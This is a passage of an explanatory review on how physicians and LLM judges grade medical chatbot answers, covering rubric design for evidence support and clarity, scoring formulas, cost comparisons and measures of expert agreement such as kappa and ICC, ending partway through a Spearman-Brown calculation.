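# Human experts and LLM judges as graders of health answers: evidence support, clarity and strictness

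## How health answers are graded by people and by models

Grading a health answer means judging whether a written reply to a medical question is accurate, safe to act on, and clear to the person who asked. The replies discussed here come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that over 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions. Clinicians used to do the grading, but a second LLM now does a growing share of it, scoring the first model's answer against written standards.

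The *answering model* is the model whose answer is being graded. A *subject-matter expert* is a person qualified in the field, such as a physician for a question about heart rhythm or a dietitian for one about salt. An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to grade another model's answer. Experts and judges both use *criteria*, each of which is a single quality to grade. The *rubric* is the written set of criteria with their scales.

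*Evidence support*, a common criterion, is how far a cited source, supplied guidance or accepted medical knowledge backs the answer's claims. *Faithfulness* is narrower and requires only that the answer add nothing to the source text supplied to the grader, so a true answer can still be unfaithful. *Clarity* is how easily the intended reader can follow the answer and find its main point.

A *strict* judge scores the same answers lower than the experts do, and a *lenient* one scores them higher. *Discrimination* is the ability to score better answers above worse ones, regardless of the pass mark. A judge that took exactly one point off every expert score would be strict but would still rank the answers in the same order as the experts.

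### One question, two graders

"How serious is atrial fibrillation?" is one of 3,375 commonly searched questions in HealthSearchQA, a dataset Google researchers published with *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Suppose a model answers that the condition is common and usually manageable but doesn't mention stroke.

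Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected questions from community health workers in Rwanda and had local clinicians grade the answers. A clinician reads the question and the reply, then scores the reply from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The reply above would lose points under "omission of important information" for the missing stroke warning. A digression on the history of the electrocardiogram would lose it points under irrelevant content. Another criterion, clear communication, covers structure and tone for the intended audience.

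A second clinician grades the same reply independently, and the two then compare scores. Scores one point apart, such as a 3 and a 4, can stand. If the gap is larger, such as a 2 and a 4, the two clinicians discuss it under the supervision of a third. The researchers dropped 18 of the 524 sampled questions because the evaluators could not settle their differences, so the two sets of remaining scores never differ by more than a point.

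The second route, grading by models, is shorter. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges grade the Rwandan answers. Each judge received the question, the answer and a prompt containing the full rubric, four examples of human scores, and an instruction not to let length or phrasing affect the result. It returned eleven scores and a brief justification. For the atrial fibrillation reply, a judge might give a 4 for medical consensus and a 2 for omission, and note that the reply never mentions stroke. The justification makes a grade easier to audit, though it can be fluent even when the score is wrong.

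Some set-ups also give the judge a reference answer or a source. In an early experiment on school-level mathematics, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, given a plain prompt, accepted a wrong solution as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt included a reference solution, it failed in 3 of 20. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answers it was judging.

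In health, the equivalent of the reference solution is a guideline or a physician's model answer. A judge given one can check a claim about blood thinners, for example, against the text instead of relying only on what it learned in training. The judges in the Rwandan study had no such reference, and Williams and colleagues think that including local clinical guidelines in the prompt might have brought their grades closer to the clinicians'.

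### Scores, pairs and checklists

The Rwandan form is an example of *single-answer scoring*, in which the grader looks at one answer and puts a number on each criterion:

> Clear communication: 4 out of 5.

Scoring each answer on its own is the usual form in health research. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found it in 42 of 49 studies. It needs only one grading per answer, but the scores have no fixed reference point. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes, and that they may not show small differences between two good answers.

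*Pairwise comparison* puts two answers to the same question side by side:

> Which answer omits more important information? Answer B.

That question is one of nine that physicians answered when evaluating Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first had answers to 140 questions scored one at a time, which did not clearly separate the model's answers from those of physicians. When physicians compared answers side by side on 1,066 questions, they preferred the model's on eight of the nine points. The physician-written answers did better on the ninth, which covered inaccurate or irrelevant content. The clearer result is partly due to the much larger sample, not only the change in format. The model's answers were also longer, with a median of 794 characters against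 337.5 for the physicians' on the smaller set, and Singhal and colleagues say that length may have helped the model's answers.

Grading answers in pairs takes many comparisons. Six answers to one question, the number in the Rwandan study, make fifteen pairs. An LLM judge may need to grade each pair twice, because the order of the answers can change its verdict. In a deliberately hard test with near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap only 65% of the time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues therefore ran both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice. A more basic limit, for human graders as well as models, is that a comparison gives a winner even when both answers are dangerous.

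The third form is the *pass/fail checklist*, which breaks quality into narrow requirements:

> States that atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke: not met.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method) built on this plan. It has 30 such criteria for each of 2,500 cases. The judge receives the case, the answer and one criterion, and returns true or false with a short rationale. If the judge's output is garbled, the criterion counts as unmet.

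Checklists can also penalise answers for including certain content. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews (generated summaries shown with search results) on medical questions. Of its 41,180 criteria, 12,218 described content that an answer should avoid. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, assessed each criterion in a separate request. The researchers had removed links and citation markers, so these grades concern what the text stated, not whether its sources supported it.

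A checklist still needs a rule for turning verdicts into a score, and the choice of rule matters more than one might expect. The simplest is the share of criteria met. Zheng, Li and colleagues thought this too generous to answers that pick up scattered points while missing the essentials, so they added a score that gives no credit below ten criteria. For an answer that meets *s* of the 30, the score is

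100 × max(0, *s* − 9) / 21.

An answer that meets 15 criteria gets 50% under the first rule and about 29% under the second. One that meets nine gets 30% under the first and zero under the second. The researchers based the threshold of ten on answers they had physicians write for 285 of the cases. A separate group of physicians found that those answers met 10.19 criteria on average. Both rules count every criterion equally, so omitting a stroke warning lowers the score no more than omitting a courtesy. Zheng, Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave weighting for later work.

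### From physician panels to model graders

Expert grading of health answers draws heavily on the work behind Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2. For the 2022 paper, Google's researchers used focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to develop twelve grading questions, on matters such as scientific consensus, the extent and likelihood of harm, correct and incorrect reasoning, missing content and bias. Three clinicians tried the form on 25 answers per dataset, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians' ratings converged. Nine clinicians then graded the full set, with one clinician grading each answer. Five lay people separately rated how helpful the answers were. The Rwandan form derives from this one through Med-PaLM 2 and adds local context, among other things.

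LLMs were first used as judges outside medicine. In 2023 Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a general-purpose grader of chatbots and reported over 80% agreement with human preferences, the same level that humans reached with one another. The result did much to gain the method acceptance, but it is now dated and was not about health. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, the 80 test questions ranged from travel writing to algebra, and the human votes recorded which reply people preferred, which for a medical question can be the worse advice.

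Health researchers still took up the method quickly. Of the 49 studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, one dates from 2023, twelve from 2024, and 36 from 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. Benchmarks were also moving from multiple-choice examinations towards open-ended answers, which cannot be marked with an answer key. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) describes grading by rubric and LLM judge as the dominant response to the cost of this change. Physicians write the criteria once, and a model can apply them any number of times. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025 with criteria from 262 physicians and GPT-4.1 as the grader.

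Its successor, HealthBench Professional, consists of 525 cases in which a clinician asks the question. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a version of the score that adjusts for answer length, since length can influence automated grading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on the new benchmark and answers by physicians scored 43.7, although the physicians had unlimited time and internet access. How far that gap can be trusted depends partly on the grader.

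Checks on the graders have lagged behind their use. Thirteen of the 49 studies in the review used no human validators, and the rest used a median of three.

### What a grade costs

The main reason to use an LLM judge is its lower cost. The Rwandan clinicians received about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated. The most expensive of the five judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, cost about $0.118 per evaluation in English and $0.122 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The higher of those prices is about 1/75 of the clinicians' fee.

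Grading also cost more than answering, for both people and models. A general practitioner in the same project earned $5.43 for writing an answer, well below the fee for grading one. An English answer from the answering models cost about a third of a cent on average, so the most expensive judge cost over thirty times as much as the answer it graded.

A fee of $9.17 per answer is affordable for a one-off test of a few hundred answers, but not for continuous checking. Williams and colleagues argue that deployed systems need continuous checking because a model may later give an unsafe answer to a question it once answered safely. Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost for Rwanda, which has about 60,000 community health workers. If each worker asked one question per working day, and evaluators accepted a tenth of the actual fee, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year. At 12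 cents an answer, it would cost roughly $1.7 million.

These figures slightly understate the cost of the LLM judge because they leave out the people who write the rubric and the experts whose scores are needed to check the judge. They may also understate the cost of human grading, since two clinicians graded each Rwandan answer and a third supervised. Neither correction comes close to closing the cost gap between the two.

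An LLM judge's grade is useful only if it is close to the one an expert would have given, and the early evidence on this conflicts. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but the best judge in the Rwandan study matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. Whether a judge can stand in for an expert needs to be checked for each criterion, because a judge might be reliable on clarity and poor on evidence support, or the reverse, and an average over the whole rubric would hide the difference. Williams and colleagues also point out that medicine has no complete definition of a correct answer, so when a judge and a clinician disagree, the clinician may be the one who is wrong.

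## Writing criteria for evidence support and clarity

A criterion as brief as "well supported" or "clear" leaves the grader to decide what to check. Two graders can agree about everything in an answer and still mark it differently, because each has a different question in mind. Take an invented case. A patient asks, "What can I take for my sore knee?", and the answering model replies:

> The drug leaflet describes ibuprofen as an NSAID that inhibits prostaglandin synthesis. Knee pain is common among runners. Take ibuprofen with food, at the lowest dose that works and for as few days as possible. It is a reasonable choice for a sore knee.

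The grader has three documents. The leaflet contains the statement about prostaglandins. Official guidance on knee pain recommends ibuprofen and gives the same advice on food and dose. The patient's record lists apixaban, a blood thinner.

| What the criterion means | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence support** | | |
| The cited source backs the claim | Pass | The leaflet describes ibuprofen in these terms |
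| The answer stays within the supplied guidance | Fail | Runners and prostaglandins are absent from the guidance |
| The answer agrees with medical consensus | Pass | The advice is standard for an otherwise healthy adult |
| The answer uses the patient's record properly | Fail | Ibuprofen taken with apixaban raises the risk of bleeding |
| **Clarity** | | |
| Grammar | Pass | There are no errors |
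| Organisation | Fail | The recommendation comes last |
| Focus | Fail | The patient did not ask about runners |
| Brevity | Pass | The answer has 44 words |
| Ease for a lay reader | Fail | "NSAID" and "prostaglandin synthesis" have no explanation |

The answer gets four passes and five fails, and each verdict is reasonable on its own terms.

### Four meanings of evidence support

An answer can pass a check on its sources even when its most important claims are poorly supported. In the example, the leaflet supports a remark about chemistry, but the advice the patient will act on has no citation. A criterion about sources therefore has to specify which claims need a citation.

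Few studies grade an answer's sources. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people graded health answers from LLMs. Forty-five graded whether the facts were correct. Twelve graded agreement with guidelines, the medical literature or health policy, and ten graded the evidence or references behind the answer. Only three graded both.

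Faithfulness to supplied guidance is a much stricter standard. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tests answers to questions drawn from UK government public health guidance, and distinguishes faithfulness from factual consistency, which requires only that the parts of the answer related to the guidance be accurate. The sentence about runners fails on faithfulness but does not affect factual consistency.

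This strictness suits a service that must repeat only official advice, but it causes problems elsewhere. If the knee-pain page doesn't cover blood thinners, a warning not to combine ibuprofen with apixaban also counts as an unfaithful addition, even though it is the sentence this patient most needs.

An answer's use of a patient's record can also be graded in several parts. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 17,688 criteria for the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. One group of criteria covers whether the answer identifies and uses the key evidence in the record, and another covers whether it adds claims that the record does not support. The decision itself gets a separate score.

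Scoring evidence use separately from decision quality matters a great deal because a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. When the task was to choose examinations before a diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 94.3 out of 100 for using the key evidence, and HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 93.1. Their scores for decision quality were 96.7 and 37.3, a difference that a single "evidence" score would have hidden. In the knee example, an answer that mentioned the apixaban but still recommended ibuprofen would show the same pattern as HealthGPT-Pro-4B.

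Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompts they gave the models. With detailed, checklist-like prompts, the models made better decisions but were less faithful to the record.

### What counts as clear

Clarity is a common but loosely defined criterion. Yang and colleagues found it in 27 of the 71 studies they reviewed, more often in public health (20 of 45) than in clinical work (7 of 26). All 27 graded whether the intended audience could understand the answer, and five also graded its organisation. The labels for criteria are unreliable, since studies used "usefulness" for different qualities, which the reviewers had to sort under relevance, completeness or clarity. Five of the 71 studies did not define their criteria at all.

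Graders can still apply a written definition differently if it combines several qualities in one item. Feldman and colleagues required that an answer communicate its main point clearly and be "grammatically correct, focused, and easy to follow". The knee answer meets the grammar requirement and arguably none of the others. If an expert fails it and an LLM judge passes it, the two scores alone can't show whether they disagree about how readable the prose is, or agree about that but give grammar different weight.

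The intended reader is the other thing a definition tends to leave out. Yang and colleagues point to studies in which clinicians rated how comprehensible an answer would be to patients, which they regard as a poor match between the grader and the criterion. A physician reads "NSAID" without noticing it. A criterion can compensate to some extent by naming the reader and describing what that reader should be able to do. For the knee answer, separate items might read:

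Three criteria for clarity are that the answer gives the recommendation in the first sentence, explains or avoids every term that an adult without medical training would not know, and contains nothing unrelated to the patient's question.

A grader can settle each of these items by pointing to the text. They make the form longer, however, and an answer could satisfy all three and still be tiresome to read.

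### Choosing a scale

Graders can score an answer on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree" (a Likert scale) or with a checklist of yes/no items. These items may be general, such as "explains its medical terms", or written for one case, such as "warns against ibuprofen because the patient takes apixaban". Five-point scales are the usual choice. Among studies that used a single method, Yang and colleagues counted 24 that used a five-point scale and two that used a checklist.

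General ratings of clarity can be very unstable. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), medical residents acted as patients in video consultations with physicians and with AI systems, then scored each consultation on two forms. One form had general five-point items, and the other had items written for the case, scored from 0 to 2 with a description of each level. Two residents acted out each of ten cases, so the researchers could compare how the two ranked the physicians, Google's system and OpenAI's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

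Tau was 0.144 for the general item on explaining information clearly and 0.227 for the one on explaining it with structure. It was 0.609 for the case-specific communication and counselling items combined, and 0.915 for the whole case-specific form. Some of that gap is unrelated to the items' wording, because a total over many items is more stable than a single rating. The residents also scored separate performances of each case, so a low tau may reflect differences between the conversations.

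On the general form, the item on asking about family history had a tau of 0.862, which suggests that the five-point scale is not the main problem. Raters can observe whether a doctor asked about the family, while judging whether an explanation was clear depends much more on taste.

### Google's adaptive yes/no rubrics

In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025), Google researchers broke broad criteria with Likert or free-text responses into many narrow yes/no items. They tested the change on questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Agreement between raters rose significantly, as measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders.

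The full list of items was too long for people to fill in. The researchers therefore used Gemini, Google's LLM, to check each item separately for relevance to the question and answer. The shortened, "adaptive" forms kept the gain in agreement and took about half as long as the Likert forms, for both experts and non-experts.

Gemini's filter classified 77% of items correctly, judged against the majority view of three medical experts. Metwally and McDuff take the unchanged ICC to mean that an imperfect filter is good enough. That seems right for agreement between raters but less certain for accuracy, because two raters using a form without the apixaban item can agree with each other while both miss the danger.

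A further test examined how well yes/no and Likert items detect bad answers. An LLM answered health questions twice for each of 141 people with conditions such as diabetes or high cholesterol, once with the person's full data and once without the key biomarkers and with an instruction to ignore personal data. An automated grader then scored both answers. The first answer scored consistently and substantially higher on yes/no items, while the difference on Likert items was smaller and erratic. The design favours yes/no items to some degree, because the answer to an item about whether a particular blood result was used will almost automatically change when that result is removed. Still, the five-point scale is poorly suited to this purpose if it often fails to separate a personalised answer from a generic one.

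### Case-specific items for an LLM judge

Items written for the case also appear to help LLM judges. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, used a language model to turn physicians' replies on online medical forums into yes/no items, about six per case. One item rewards naming norovirus as the likely cause of an illness, and another penalises suggesting antibiotics for a viral infection. Each item has a weight from −10 to 10 . The score for an answer is

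(sum of the weights of the items it meets) / (sum of all the positive weights),

with negative results raised to 0. Suppose the knee question has three items: warning about apixaban (+10), advice on dose (+4) and recommending ibuprofen to this patient (−10). The invented answer meets the last two and gets (4 − 10)/14, which becomes 0. On a checklist with equal weights and no penalties, the dose advice would have earned it half marks.

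Yan and colleagues compared two LLM judges with two physicians on 50 cases. The judge that used case-specific items had a correlation of 0.54 with the physicians' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judge that gave each answer one overall score had a correlation of 0.26, which could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The comparison somewhat favors the first judge, because the physicians marked the answers against the same items it used. The physicians also agreed with each other on individual items more closely than the first judge agreed with them.

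### Where finer grading helps and where it hurts

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that whether finer-grained grading helps depends on the criterion. The researchers took 100 real patient questions, each with three answers (one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1). They hired six physicians to grade the 300 question-answer pairs, with three physicians per pair. The physicians rated whole answers in one condition and up to six individual sentences per answer in the other. Both conditions used a five-point scale, which the researchers later collapsed to three points.

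The criteria were correctness (agreement with current medical knowledge), relevance to the question, and communication of risks. The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise if graders picked among the options at random:

kappa = (*P* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*),

where *P* is the share of matching ratings and *k* is the number of options. They then gave the same two sets of instructions to an LLM judge, GPT-4o.

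| Criterion | Kappa among experts, whole answers | Kappa among experts, single sentences | Effect of sentence-level grading on the judge's agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | Improved |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | Worsened |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | Improved, but still low |

With three options, the change for correctness means that matching ratings rose from about 83% to 93%, while for relevance they fell from about 81% to 55%. Bologna and colleagues suggest that a grader can check a factual claim one sentence at a time, whereas relevance depends on the whole answer. A missing warning is even harder to grade this way, because there is no sentence to point to. The gain on risks was also fragile. When the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one yes/no verdict per answer, kappa among the experts dropped to 0.27, and the judge's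 agreement with the experts worsened on all three criteria.

The improvement in agreement on correctness is probably somewhat overstated, because the experts rated nearly every sentence correct and Randolph's kappa does not correct for graders who almost always choose the same option. The physicians' own answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when graded whole and 0.99 when graded sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders marked the whole answers down for being short. The short answers may also have misled through what they omitted, even if every sentence was true, and in that case the lower score was fairer.

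Grading an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for grading it as a whole. Grading three sentences instead of six took about as long as grading the whole answer, and the scores correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. This is a sensible way to save time when comparing models over hundreds of answers, but it would be a bad way to approve a single answer, because a dangerous sentence may be among those left ungraded.

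Bologna and colleagues did not grade clarity, but their results give some guidance on it. Grammar and jargon can be judged within sentences, so finer grading should suit them. Organisation and brevity are properties of the whole answer. Focus is close to relevance, and their definition partly covers it by excluding unrelated information. For evidence support, the same reasoning favours checking citations and faithfulness claim by claim, and judging use of the patient's record on the answer as a whole. Completeness again raises the problem of missing content, and *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tests three increasingly detailed rubrics for completeness.

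### Who writes the items

Someone has to write case-specific items for every case, which is expensive if that person is a clinician. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how rubrics written by clinicians and by OpenAI's o3 model ranked the same outputs from Hyperscribe, a clinical AI system. In the first four experiments, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and the model's. In the last three, it was 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and the model's.

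The model's rubrics thus caught up, but partly because the clinicians' rubrics had come to agree less with one another. Even at their highest agreement, two clinicians' rubrics ranked only about four in five pairs of outputs in the same order. Yes/no items can make graders agree on whether an answer meets a requirement, but the experts who write the items still differ over what to require.

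## Collecting expert ratings and finding how far experts agree

Experts using the same rubric still grade some answers differently. Their rate of agreement is the baseline for an LLM judge, since it is unreasonable to expect a judge to match a physician more closely than a second physician does. That rate depends a good deal on which experts researchers recruit and how they prepare them.

### Choosing the experts

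Studies count a wide range of people as experts. The panel in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, on diabetic nerve pain, ranged from a chief physician with 27 years of clinical experience to a resident with three, and included a nurse. For ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues used 135 physicians, 80 of them residents, and had a chief physician check quality. Bologna and colleagues hired their six physicians on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, at $25 an hour. They asked for credentials and ran two pilot rounds, but acknowledge that some credentials could be outdated or false. The physicians' specialties included pathology and radiology, although the questions were about primary care.

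It is unclear how much such a mismatch matters. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign in the HealthBench data that grading within one's own specialty affected disagreement. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, a method too crude to rule out an effect.

Cost mostly determines the number of graders, and two per answer is common, but two graders who disagree leave no majority. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) compromised by having all ten of their physicians grade the answers to 200 shared questions and two physicians grade the answers to each of the other 3,600. The shared questions make it possible to compare each physician with the rest, while the other questions add breadth and each take about a fifth of the effort.

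Shared items can also expose a careless grader. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) had six medical experts each grade 200 items, including 15 controls, and removed one expert whose grades on the controls were out of line. Removing an outlier is a reasonable precaution, but it almost inevitably raises the measured agreement, and it isn't possible to tell from the grades alone whether the expert was careless or just stricter.

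### Training and blinding

*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had the most thorough preparation of these studies. The researchers put 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease to six chatbots and had five specialists grade all 252 answers. For each question they wrote down in advance what a good answer should contain and which errors or omissions would matter clinically, working mainly from published guidelines.

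The specialists then attended a 90-minute training session and practised on 30 answers to five other questions. They discussed any practice answer on which their safety verdicts differed or their accuracy or empathy scores were at least two points apart. During the real grading, they worked alone, and the researchers locked the scores before combining them. Separate practice answers matter because two people who have discussed an answer no longer judge it independently.

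Graders can agree fairly well without such a session if the task is narrow. The German physicians worked from written guidelines but did not practise or discuss the grading together. They marked answers to flashcard questions as correct or incorrect, with the flashcard's own answer on the screen, and their average Cohen's kappa across pairs was 0.612 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). When they rated how difficult each question was, with nothing to check against, agreement on a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.208. Seeing the flashcard's answer probably helped them agree, but it would also have pulled all ten physicians towards the same mistake wherever that answer was wrong or too narrow.

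Researchers usually hide the model's name from graders, who may favour a familiar model. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* warns that blinded graders might still recognise a model by its wording, formatting or lists.

### Averaging, voting and adjudication

When experts disagree, researchers can average the scores, take a vote or ask another expert to decide (*adjudication*). Yu and colleagues took a majority vote on safety, a yes/no criterion, and averaged the five scores for every other criterion.

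An average can hide a serious disagreement. If one expert gives a 2 and another a 4, the average is a 3, which neither chose. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, an ophthalmology study, therefore averaged its three experts' scores only when they differed by less than two points. The experts discussed larger gaps, as the Rwandan clinicians did, and a fourth expert decided if they still disagreed.

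In the pancreatitis study, a third gastroenterologist saw both earlier ratings and set the final score for each disputed item. In the German study, the tenth physician graded the disputed answers independently, and the researchers counted that grade as one more vote. When two graders split on a yes/no question, the third grader decides the outcome under either method, but grading independently prevents that person from deferring to whichever colleague seems more senior or confident.

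Having a third expert settle every difference is expensive and often unnecessary. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two experts scored 360 answers from 0 to 24 and gave different totals for 125 of them. Most of these totals differed by one or two points, and the researchers sent only the 18 answers with gaps of three to eight points to a third expert.

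Many disagreements also turn out to be trivial. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) covers 500 items about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. The experts agreed outright on 326 and adjudication settled another 143. The researchers excluded the remaining 31, nearly all because both experts had abstained. The adjudicated items break down as follows:

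| Reason for the disagreement | Items |
|---|---|
| Equivalent or interchangeable responses | 56 |
| Clinically insignificant difference | 52 |
| Clinically significant difference | 12 |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | 10 |
| One expert abstained | 8 |
| Different level of detail | 5 |

A raw agreement rate of 65% therefore understates how much these experts agreed on anything that would affect a patient. Calculating agreement after adjudication overstates it, because adjudication has already removed the disputes. The pancreatitis researchers avoided this second error by using the original ratings to measure agreement and the adjudicated scores to compare chatbots.

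### How often physicians split on HealthBench

The HealthBench data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer paired with one criterion, which the physician marks as met or not met. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for criteria about hedging to 30.0% for criteria about seeking missing context.

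To find where the variation in grades comes from, the researchers fitted a statistical model with one effect for each physician and one for each of the 34 criteria.

| Source | Share of variation in grades | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians pass more answers than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Remainder | 81.8% | Everything else |

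The small physician share means that few of these physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians could still disagree with one another, because two people can each pass 77% of the cases but pass different ones.

Borgohain and Mariathas used the physicians' pass rate as a measure of quality and found that physicians disagreed most on borderline answers, in the middle of the range. Physicians disagreed on 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If two physicians each pass an answer with probability *p*, independently of each other, they disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. When Borgohain and Mariathas calculated each case's quality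 without the physicians' grades on that case, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only about 3% of it.

Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some HealthBench questions by kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *reducible* if one more fact could remove it, as when a patient asks about ibuprofen without listing other medicines, and *irreducible* if the medical evidence is itself unsettled.

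| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without, so the last ratio is (28.0/72.0) / (13.2/86.8), or about 2.55. Real medical ambiguity made essentially no difference, possibly because an answer to an unsettled question only has to acknowledge the uncertainty, which is easy to check. When facts are missing, each physician may imagine a different patient.

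Giving graders complete cases may reduce disagreement, but the evidence is weaker than the odds ratio suggests. The labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't appear to hold the criteria constant, and questions with missing facts probably have criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer asked for the right information.

### What the remainder contains

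Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise, meaning physicians' differing reactions to particular cases plus each physician's own inconsistency. This interpretation overstates the disagreement, because their model has no term for the case.

Some answers meet a given criterion and others fail it, and the model can only count that difference in the remainder. The remainder could therefore be very large even if all 186 physicians agreed on every case.

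A better estimate starts from the pass rate. If two physicians each passed 77% of cases at random, they would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of them. They actually disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of

1 − 0.225/0.354 ≈ 0.36.

The figure is approximate because graders have more chances to disagree in cases with more than two of them. Borgohain and Mariathas also estimate that about 22.0% of *pairs* of graders disagree, which would raise the result to 0.38.

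This number is roughly the share of the variation that two physicians grading the same case have in common. The criterion accounts for about 16 of those 36 percentage points. The other 20 or so must come from the case, meaning that both physicians saw whether that particular answer met the criterion. Subtracting those 20 points from the 82% remainder leaves about 62% of the variation as disagreement, which is still most of it.

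Some of the 62% may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate this inconsistency from lasting differences of opinion. Bologna and colleagues tested consistency on a small scale by having their six physicians regrade six answers at the end of the study. For whole answers, the physicians repeated their earlier grade 97% of the time on correctness, 86% on relevance and 47% on communication of risks. With 36 repeat gradings per criterion, these figures are very uncertain. But if physicians match their own earlier grades on a criterion only about half the time, it makes little sense to fault a colleague or an LLM judge for matching them no more often.

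### Four experts and a close choice

Agreement can be much lower when experts have to make one overall choice between similar texts. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025) asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of summaries of medical questions, answers and conversations. For each pair, each expert chose the better summary or called a tie. All four agreed 19.2% of the time on average, and at least three agreed 54.0% of the time. Average kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets.

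Unanimity among four people is a demanding standard. If the experts had picked among the three options at random, all four would have agreed 3.7% of the time, and at least three would have agreed 33% of the time. They agreed more often than chance on both measures, but only slightly more often on the second.

The task itself made disagreement likely. The written guidelines listed coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and each expert had to combine all four into one verdict, often on summaries that were close in quality. Unanimity was lowest (12%) on one set of short patient questions, where two summaries have little room to differ, and highest (28%) on a set of longer biomedical answers.

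Chen and colleagues also recruited two people without medical training, who made joint decisions on three of the simpler datasets. Their choice matched the experts' majority in 38% of pairs. Across all five datasets, each expert matched the majority of the other three about 45% of the time on average. Medical expertise seems to have made little difference to which summary people preferred, although the non-experts reported trouble spotting factual errors in the longer texts.

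### What extra raters buy

Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their individual quirks. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much. If *r* is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the mean of *k* raters is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For accuracy in the kidney disease study, the ICC for one specialist was 0.647. With five specialists the formula gives

(5 × 0.647) / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588 ≈ 0.902,

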